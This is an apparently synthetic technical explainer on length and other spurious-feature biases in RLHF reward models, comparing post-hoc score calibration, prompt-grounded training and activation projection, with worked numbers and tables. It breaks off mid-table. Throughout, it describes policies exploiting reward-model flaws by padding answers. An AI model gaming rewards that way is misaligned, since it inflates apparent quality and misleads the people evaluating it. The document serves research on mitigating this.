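# Reward models and spurious features: correcting named biases or grounding scores in the prompt

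## How reward models learn from comparisons, and why they learn to reward length

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for the response's quality. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to choose among a language model's responses or to train the language model further. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

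Reward models are known to often score answers higher for features that do not make them better, above all length. A language model optimised against these scores then produces more of those features. Researchers have tried two kinds of repair. One is to name the feature and remove its effect from the finished reward model. The other is to train the reward model so that its score depends on how the answer relates to the prompt, without a list of features to discount. Judging either repair requires knowing how reward models are trained, because the flaw follows fairly directly from the training procedure.

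### From comparisons to a single number

Reward models learn from human choices. In the usual procedure, described in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), labelers see a prompt and, most often, two answers, and pick the better one. Each judgement is recorded as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model starts as a copy of an ordinary language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that outputs one number, a weighted sum of the model's last internal activations.

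Nobody tells the model what number an answer deserves. The labels contain only winners and losers, and the link from these to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, given prompt $x$, as the sigmoid of the difference in scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

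A score gap of 1 means a predicted preference of about 73%, a gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over all pairs, where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. With natural logarithms, the loss for a pair is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the chosen response scores 1 lower.

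The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that comparisons determine rewards only up to an offset, which can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a proof therefore does not mean the poem is better, and any statistic that pools scores over many prompts includes these arbitrary offsets.

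### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the model scores highest. N can be large, and Lamparth and colleagues use 64 in their tests. Only the order of the scores within each prompt matters for this method.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model (the "policy", in the field's jargon) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

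$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their distributions over answers are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability relative to a rival's by about 7.4, even if the point came from padding.

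For mathematics and code, a verifier that automatically checks the result can replace the reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward and found that responses to open-ended requests improved only with a reward model, while training with a verifier left their quality low for every source of prompts.

RewardBench, built by Lambert and colleagues, is one of two measures that come up constantly in this literature. It tests the reward model directly on 2,985 trios of a prompt, a better response and a worse one, covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. In many trios, the worse response has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug in a program. Accuracy is how often the reward model scores the better response higher, and random guessing gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with new human prompts, and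 models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

The length-controlled win rate measures the final language model. It is part of AlpacaEval, in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Prompting for more detail easily inflates the plain win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one GPT-4 model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. They correct for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. This narrowed the GPT-4 model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and raised the rank correlation with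 Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length, so a difference of two or three points on this measure is weak evidence.

### Why length lowers the loss

Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs in a dataset. A reward model that could only compare lengths would minimise its loss by scoring the longer answer about 0.41 higher, since $\sigma(0.41) \approx 0.6$. Its average loss would fall from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to 0.673. That gain is small but very easy to achieve, because it requires no understanding of the question and no fact-checking.

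Real preference datasets favor longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues in which a language model wrote both the good and the bad answers on instruction). Always picking the longer answer was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. These skews are mild, but the reward models trained on the datasets tied their scores to length much more tightly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

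A minority of easy training pairs seems to turn a mild skew towards longer answers into a strong preference for length. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero, so the reward model had barely learned them. The pairs it scored with confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly ones where it favoured the longer answer and the shorter one was right. Removing the overall skew does not always help. After the researchers balanced the RLCD data by length, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

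Length is the best-studied of several surface features that reward models learn to reward. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if many of the better answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, Bradley–Terry training can increase the weight of detail and politeness on every prompt, even where they are irrelevant. In mathematics, the model may rely on how detailed a solution looks, because correctness is harder to learn. These surface cues do predict the chosen response in the training data, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) stresses, so a model that learns them is not malfunctioning.

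The loss also includes the prompt $x$ in its formula but doesn't penalise a reward function that depends only on the response $y$. Such a function can fit many pairs using length, exclamation marks and a confident tone, which can all be detected without the prompt. Researchers have since measured what share of trained models' scores comes from the response alone.

### The length-only reward of 2023

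Singhal and colleagues then asked how much the learned reward models were adding. They threw the reward model away and ran PPO with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward peaks at a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The language models were 7-billion-parameter Llama models. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained models' outputs with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset.

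| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length of starting model's answers (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO with the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean length after PPO with the length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate when picking the longest of 8 starting-model answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

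The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues grant that their simulated annotators may favour long answers, but this probably doesn't explain the whole result. As the last row of the table shows, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than length-only training did on WebGPT and RLCD (141 and 117 tokens), yet it won far less often. So training towards a target length changed more than the token count. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty is responsible, because a model that must write more without straying into repetition may learn to write more descriptively. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53%, 58% and 51%.

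The result is therefore stronger evidence against the reward models of the time than against the language models trained with them. The panel judged that those language models did improve, but the learned reward, despite all its human labels, contributed little that counting tokens could not.

This finding comes from small models and the open datasets of 2023, so it should not be taken as a description of current reward models. The tendency to reward length persists, though. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a standard RLHF run in which the average answer of Qwen3-8B, an open model, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A run with a reward rescaled for length did as well or better on the same benchmark at 1,178 tokens, so the extra thousand or so tokens had improved the results very little. *One Bias After Another* (2026) documents that length bias and several other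 biases persist in current reward models.

### When length deserves some reward

Length is sometimes relevant to quality because some questions need long answers. For example, a reward model should not give full marks to a three-sentence response to a request for a week of lesson plans.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits what a judge rewards into desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. Pasting three copies of GPT-4's answer together tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below the original's 50%. Asking for detail, which does add information, raised the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. The judge was a prompted GPT-4, not a trained reward model, so the experiment shows that long answers can win because they contain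 more information, but not that reward models favour them for that reason.

Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods for removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. The direction of the bias also varies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions in mathematical reasoning.

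A spurious feature is a property of a response that predicts the preference labels but does not itself make the response better. In Lamparth and colleagues' formal version, a feature is spurious if, over a given distribution of prompts and responses, the expected true quality does not vary with it when the prompt and every other feature on a chosen list are held fixed. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the list. Length may be spurious if the list includes completeness, but otherwise it stands in for completeness and counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a partly informative feature like length will generally count as relevant under their definition.

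If every chosen answer in a dataset is both longer and more complete than its rival, the comparisons cannot show whether answers were chosen for length or completeness. A reward for either quality, or for any mixture of the two, fits the data perfectly. More pairs of the same kind would not help. Separating the two requires pairs in which neither answer is both longer and more complete, or an assumption from outside the data. Correcting named biases and grounding scores in the prompt each add a different assumption.

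### Two strategies

Post-hoc correction changes a finished reward model's scores or activations to remove the effect of a named feature, without retraining. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write the observed score as the sum of an underlying true reward and a bias term that depends only on one measurable characteristic, such as length in characters. Subtracting an estimate of the bias term should leave an approximation of the true reward. Someone has to choose the characteristic and define how to measure it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for instance, lists five, each with its own counting rule: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Post-hoc correction also assumes that the named feature carries no real quality, which is only partly true for length.

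A reward model's score can be thought of as having a prompt-free part, which depends on the response alone, and a prompt-related part, which depends on the prompt and response together. Grounding tries to make the score depend mainly on the prompt-related part. A common method adds training pairs in which a response written for another prompt loses to one written for the current prompt. For example, a polished 400-word answer about photosynthesis has to score badly on a question about tax, so polish and length don't predict which response should win in these pairs. Grounding doesn't require anyone to list spurious features such as exclamation marks, but it relies on the outside assumption that fit to the prompt is a good enough stand-in for quality.

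### When one intervenes and what one names

The stage at which someone intervenes is a separate question from whether they must name the unwanted feature or the wanted signal in advance. Describing the contrast as "after training" against "during training" conflates the two.

Many training-time methods explicitly target length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train a second, much smaller reward model alongside the main one and add noise to its input, so that it can learn little beyond crude patterns like length. After training, they discard the small model and keep the main one. The small model is designed to capture length, though it never receives length as a number. Other training-time methods target neither a named bias nor fit to the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains the model's internal representation to keep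 information that bears on human preference and filter out the rest. *Patterning in Practice* is harder to classify by stage, because it diagnoses a finished reward model and then retrains it on reweighted pairs.

Singhal and colleagues compared two interventions that both changed the reward model's training data. Length balancing targets length directly, discarding pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter. Random pairing does not mention length and adds pairs in which an answer to another prompt loses. On WebGPT, balancing took the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Random pairing lowered the correlation only to 0.35 but left accuracy at 62.5%. Results were less clear for the language models trained on these rewards. On Stack, both interventions beat standard PPO, with win rates of 57% for balancing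 and 58% for random pairing, though answers were 148 tokens long with balancing and 256 with random pairing. On RLCD, both lost to standard PPO, with win rates of 44%.

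## Correcting scores for length after training

A post-hoc correction adjusts a finished reward model's scores without changing the model. Balancing the training data by length, as Singhal and colleagues did, requires training a new model, which may be less accurate. Huang and colleagues corrected about 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single CPU. They needed only the scores and the lengths of the responses, so the approach also works for reward models whose weights are private. The correction is easy to inspect because it can be drawn as a curve showing how many points an answer loses at each length. Its effect on length bias is also easy to test, because corrected scores should no longer rise with length.

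### Three ways to subtract the effect of length

In symbols, Huang and colleagues' split of the score into a true reward and a bias term is

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(c(x))$$

where $x$ is a prompt together with a response, $c(x)$ is the response's length in characters, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $b$ is the bias term, in effect a bonus for length. When two responses compete, the bonus adds $b(c(x_1)) - b(c(x_2))$ to the gap between their scores. The task is to estimate that amount and take it away.

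The estimate rests on the assumption that length carries no real quality. Huang and colleagues' precise version is that, over a general set of prompts, the lengths of two answers reveal nothing on average about which is better:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x_1) - r^*(x_2) \mid c(x_1), c(x_2)\big] = 0$$

Any systematic link between score and length then counts as bias. The method also requires that the data contain enough responses at each length and that the bonus change gradually, so that answers of nearly equal length receive nearly equal bonuses.

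The crudest correction subtracts a guessed length bonus instead of an estimated one. A common penalty is 0.001 points per character. Suppose an answer of 1,800 characters scores 2.0 and a rival of 900 characters scores 1.5. The penalty takes 1.8 points from the long answer and 0.9 from the short one, leaving 0.2 and 0.6, so the order flips. The flip is right if the extra 900 characters restate the question and add pleasantries, but wrong if they contain the second half of a proof. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the number of characters.

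A fixed length penalty ignores which reward model produced the scores. Reward models have no common unit, so a deduction of 0.9 may be trivial for one and overwhelming for another. When Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank language models, the same penalty made one reward model's rankings worse and had no useful effect on another's. The penalty's effect also depends on the lengths in the dataset. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, against under 40% on AlpacaEval, so the same penalty has more influence on AlpacaEval. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) points out that even a single reward model's scores can vary substantially in scale from one group of sampled responses to the next.

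A better approach is to estimate the length bonus from the scores themselves, so that the correction adapts to each reward model's units and the strength of its bias. This method averages the scores of all responses in the dataset with about 1,800 characters, does the same at 900 characters, and subtracts the difference between the averages from the gap between the two answers' scores. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.1, length explains 0.3 of the 0.5-point gap, and the longer answer still wins by 0.2. With a more biased reward model, the averages might be 1.8 and 1.1. Length then explains 0.7 points, and the shorter answer wins by 0.2.

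Local averaging requires choosing a window, the range of lengths that counts as "about that length." A narrow window gives noisy averages, and a wide one blurs real changes in the bonus. Huang and colleagues set the window to the average difference in length between paired responses, and left a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten responses fell inside it. This mostly worked, but in a variant that scored responses by how much preference training had raised their probability, local averaging cut the accuracy of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat from 71.5% to 49.9%.

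Locally weighted regression, their preferred method, fits a short sloping line around each length instead of taking a flat average. To find the bonus at 1,800 characters, it works as follows:

1. Take a fixed fraction of the dataset, made up of the responses closest to 1,800 characters.
2. Give each response the weight $(1 - (d/d_{\max})^3)^3$, where $d$ is its distance from 1,800 characters and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance in the group. A response of exactly 1,800 characters counts fully and one at the edge counts for nothing.
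3. Fit a weighted straight line of score against length, and read off its height at 1,800 characters.
4. Reduce the weight of responses whose scores lie far from the fitted curve, then refit. Huang and colleagues repeated this step three times on their larger datasets.

The line's height at one answer's length, minus its height at the rival's length, is the estimated effect of length on the gap between their scores. The procedure uses no human labels. The fraction chosen in the first step makes little difference. On RewardBench, the average gain stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points as the fraction went from 0.1 to 1.

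### How much the correction helped

Huang and colleagues tested these corrections on 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard of August 2024. Regression alone raised the average score by 2.93 points. Applying the penalty first and then the regression raised it by 3.11, though four models got worse, by about one point at most. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.209 with the penalty, 0.039 with local averaging and 0.023 with regression. The penalty reduced the correlation least, partly because it left some reward models biased toward short answers.

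The gain in accuracy probably overstates how much the method improves the reward models. Choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench and 90% of the time on its Chat Hard subset, so any change that pushes a reward model away from long answers will raise its accuracy there, even if its scores track quality no better. Huang and colleagues' follow-up supports this reading. When they multiplied the estimated bonus by a constant before subtracting it, accuracy peaked at a constant of 1.4. A constant of 1 had already brought the correlation close to zero, so the further gain came from making the reward models favour short answers.

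This also means the central assumption is false on the benchmark used to test it, since length and quality are related there. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for some sets of prompts, such as one where every prompt asks for a concise answer. They let users adjust the constant if they know how length and quality are related in their own data. This is useful, but it brings back the kind of human judgement that the estimation was meant to replace.

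The same method works on other countable features. When Huang and colleagues replaced length with a count of markdown headers, lists and bold strings, regression raised RewardBench scores by an average of 1.86 points. Correcting for length and markdown together raised them by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest that the two features overlap, which their method does not handle, and that a difference in formatting may not be equivalent to a difference in length.

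A stronger test is whether corrected scores train better language models. Huang and colleagues paired two language models with two reward models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the reward model scored five responses from the language model, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on such pairs without a reinforcement learning loop.

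| Language model and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, original scores | Length-controlled win rate, corrected scores | Mean length in characters, original | Mean length in characters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B with GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B with FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
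| Gemma-2-9B with GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

Gains of seven to ten points are too large to be explained by the metric's remaining sensitivity to length. DPO on the original scores had also reduced the language models' performance on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and correcting the scores preserved more of it.

An independent test was less favourable. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compared the same penalty and regression with its own method, and two of its pairings match those above. With FsfairX, regression raised the length-controlled win rate from 37.8% to 43.1% for Llama and from 55.3% to 60.6% for Gemma. But the plain win rate fell from 49.7% to 47.1% for Llama and from 58.6% to 51.3% for Gemma. Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10, also fell, from 7.64 to 7.44 for Llama and from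 8.07 to 7.96 for Gemma. These drops could mean either that the judges like long answers or that the shorter answers had lost something useful.

The same paper's results on RM-Bench are harder to dismiss. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can identify the better answer when style varies. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, and the worse answer does in the Hard split. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would do about equally well on both.

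| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, original scores | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM (2B), original scores | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM (2B), penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM (2B), regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

Regression left GRM with almost no preference between elaborate and plain answers. It overcorrected FsfairX, turning a 39-point advantage for elaborate answers into a 20-point advantage for plain ones, with no change in overall accuracy. The DPO training pairs show the same reversal: FsfairX preferred the longer answer in 63% of pairs before the regression and 42% after it. This is unexpected, because the method is supposed to leave scores unrelated to length.

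### Why zero correlation can hide a new bias

The correlation depends on which responses it compares. A pooled correlation uses all responses to all prompts, so it compares essays with one-line factual answers. A within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt, then averages the results over prompts. Best-of-N selection chooses among responses to a single prompt, so only the within-prompt relationship can affect its choice.

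Lamparth and colleagues measured both pooled and within-prompt correlations in a 2026 re-evaluation of the regression method. They sampled 64 responses per prompt from a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using prompts from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. For each of five reward models, they fitted the correction on one group of prompts and tested it on another. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt results were quite different.

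| Reward model | AlpacaEval, within-prompt correlation | Win rate of corrected picks | GSM8K, within-prompt correlation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
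| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

(The win rate is length-controlled and compares the answers chosen with corrected scores against those chosen with the original scores.)

After the correction, four of the five reward models tended to score shorter answers to the same prompt higher on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the correlation between score and length was stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five tended to score longer answers higher, and for four of them the correlation was stronger than before, whether it had originally been positive or negative.

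An invented example shows how this can happen. A reward model scores two short answers to a factual question and two long responses to an essay prompt. Within each prompt, an extra 200 characters adds 0.1 points, which is a mild bias. But the model also happens to score both essays much higher than both factual answers.

| Prompt | Length in characters | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
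| Factual question | 200 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Factual question | 400 | 1.1 | 0.31 |
| Essay | 1,800 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Essay | 2,000 | 4.3 | 0.35 |

A straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.002 points per character, four times the slope within either prompt. Subtracting it brings the pooled correlation between length and score to zero. For each prompt, the longer answer originally scored 0.1 points higher than the shorter one. The subtraction lowers its score by 0.4 points relative to the shorter answer, which now leads by 0.3.

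For a straight-line fit, the general rule is

$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\beta_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\beta_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\beta_{\text{within}}$ is the slope among answers to the same prompt, $\beta_{\text{between}}$ is the slope of prompts' average scores against their average lengths, and $w$ is the share of the variation in length that lies within prompts. In the example $w$ is under 2%, so the pooled slope comes almost entirely from the difference between the two prompts. Locally weighted regression fits a curve instead of a line, but it mixes prompts in the same way at each length.

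Bradley–Terry training allows arbitrary offsets between the scores for different prompts, and these offsets also affect the pooled curve and therefore the correction. Huang and colleagues' assumption does not rule this out, because it concerns the gap in true reward between two answers to the same prompt, whereas their estimate averages scores over answers to different prompts. The estimate also requires that scores not be systematically higher or lower for prompts that attract long answers.

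These differences are large in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated how much of the variation in reward model scores lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. So a third or more of the score variation in a pooled regression may be irrelevant to choosing among answers to the same prompt.

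The same mechanism could explain the opposite result on GSM8K. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and a small language model will get more of them wrong and so receive lower scores. The pooled curve would then slope downwards, or at least be too flat, and subtracting it would give longer solutions an undeserved bonus. This account is plausible, but the within-prompt figures alone are not enough to establish it.

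Calibration did modest damage to the chosen answers. On AlpacaEval, two reward models picked worse answers, with win rates less than two points below 50%, and two picked slightly better ones. The largest loss was 3.6 points of accuracy on GSM8K. Lamparth and colleagues used one small language model and did not tune the strength of the correction for each reward model, so their results do not show that calibration usually makes answers worse. The results do show that a pooled correlation near zero is poor evidence that the bias has gone.

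The age of the reward models also matters. Calibration worked as intended for the older OpenAssistant model, which had a strong length bias within prompts. The newer models had little of this bias to remove, and *One Bias After Another* notes that some recent reward models were trained to avoid it. Huang and colleagues found that their method barely changes reward models with weak length bias, but they measured that bias with a pooled correlation, which can make a reward model look biased even when it is nearly neutral within prompts. Their finding therefore may not apply to the newer models.

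### Better estimates of the length effect

The obvious fix is to estimate the slope within prompts, and Lamparth and colleagues give a version of this. The method subtracts each prompt's average score and average length from the scores and lengths of its responses, then fits one line to all the differences. In the example above, this gives a slope of 0.0005 points per character, and subtracting the length effect leaves the two answers to each prompt tied. Arbitrary offsets between prompts no longer affect the result. The method needs several responses per prompt, which best-of-N and reinforcement learning already produce. Comparing responses to the same prompt may also help when the correction acts on activations. A probe built from such comparisons reduced within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval for all five reward models without reversing any of them.

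Each prompt's average score should be subtracted only while estimating the slope. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a large pool covering many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average, estimated from separate responses, lowered the mean human rating of the selected set for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages therefore carried some information about quality in that dataset, where human ratings also differed between prompts. They make no difference to best-of-N selection.

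Even with centring within each prompt, the correction assumes that length is unrelated to quality. The slope includes any real advantage that longer answers have, so subtracting the length effect removes that advantage too. A single line for all prompts also deducts as much per character from answers to the request for a week of lesson plans as from answers to a request for a date.

Where correctness can be checked, the effect of length on scores can be separated from the effect of correctness. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematical reasoning with a critic, a network trained to predict whether a solution will turn out correct. Long solutions were wrong more often, so some of the fall in score with length was justified. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones still scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43. Li and colleagues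 used an automatic checker to sort 512 solutions into correct and incorrect, then estimated the effect of length separately in each group. Subtracting that estimate removes the effect of length among equally correct solutions while keeping the gap between right and wrong ones. They also converted the corrected score to pass or fail, because a language model in training could exploit any remaining length bias.

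This uses labels instead of an assumption about how length relates to quality. A few hundred labels were enough here, and a checker produced them automatically. For essays or advice, people would have to rate the quality, and their ratings would need to be free of length bias.

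## Removing a feature from the model's activations

Correcting scores after the fact requires a feature that a program can measure, such as the number of characters or markdown headers. A hesitant tone is hard to measure this way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues instead locate the feature inside the reward model. They run the model on pairs of responses that differ only in the feature, find what changes in its activations, and remove that before the model computes a score.

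### From paired examples to a direction

A reward model turns text into activations, which are long lists of numbers, one list per token at each layer. The method uses the final layer's list for the last token, written $\mathbf{h}$. This is the input to the reward head, the last part of the model, which produces the score. To find the direction for length, Fein and colleagues collect $\mathbf{h}$ for long and short correct solutions to the same problems, average each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

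$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{long}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{short}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{long}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{short}} \rVert}$$

$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{long}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{short}}$ are the average activations for the long and short solutions. For any other feature, the two groups are responses with it and responses without it. The result $\mathbf{p}$ is called a difference-of-means probe. Averaging cancels out the differences between problems and leaves whatever the long versions have in common. If the long versions were also more accurate, accuracy would become part of $\mathbf{p}$, so the two groups need to match in everything except length.

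The second step, null-space projection, removes the part of an activation that lies along $\mathbf{p}$:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The number $\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h}$ is how far the activation extends in the direction $\mathbf{p}$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that component to subtract. At $\alpha = 1$ the projection removes the component completely, and above 1 it reverses the component's sign. To remove several features at once, the method first makes their directions perpendicular so it doesn't subtract any shared part twice.

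As an invented example, suppose activations have two numbers instead of thousands and the score is the first number. Short correct solutions average (2, 1) and long correct ones average (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $\mathbf{p}$ = (0.6, 0.8). For a long solution at (5, 5), $\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h}$ is 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7 times $\mathbf{p}$, or (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a score of 0.8.

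| Response | Activation | $\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h}$ | Original score | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Long, correct | (5, 5) | 7 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Long, wrong | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 4 | 2.08 | 0.16 | −1.76 |

The long wrong answer originally scores 2 points above the short correct one. At $\alpha = 1$ it scores 0.64 below it, and the two correct answers score the same. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the bias is reversed, and the long correct answer scores below the short one. The projection also shrinks the gap between the long correct and long wrong answers, from 1 to 0.64 at $\alpha = 1$, because the direction that separates right from wrong here overlaps with $\mathbf{p}$. If the two directions were identical, the projection would erase that gap.

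When the reward head is a weighted sum with weights $\mathbf{w}$, the projection lowers the score by $\alpha(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})$. The method is therefore similar to score calibration, but it uses the model's internal representation of length instead of a character count. The factor $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p}$ measures how much the head rewards the feature, and is negative if the head penalises it. The same formula can therefore correct a bias in either direction without anyone specifying the direction.

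On the example data, projection at $\alpha = 1$ makes the average activations of the long and short groups identical, so a linear reward head gives both groups the same average score. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), equal averages are equivalent to what *LEACE* (2023) defines as linear guardedness. Under this condition, no linear predictor can use the activations to reduce its expected error in predicting the feature, for any convex measure of error. Scores within individual pairs can still differ, and the group averages may differ again on other kinds of prompts.

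### Old and new reward models err in opposite directions on length

Fein and colleagues studied the five reward models from the re-evaluation of score calibration above. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa dates from 2023. The other four are recent, and one of them, Skywork-V2 Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they wrote their paper.

They had a language model attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times and kept one correct attempt (171 words on average) and one incorrect attempt (184 words). The same language model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and the same answer, averaging 477 words. The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the concise version and then with the verbose one. If verbosity has no influence, the two accuracies should match.

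| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after projection | Verbose correct answer, before → after projection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RB2 | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
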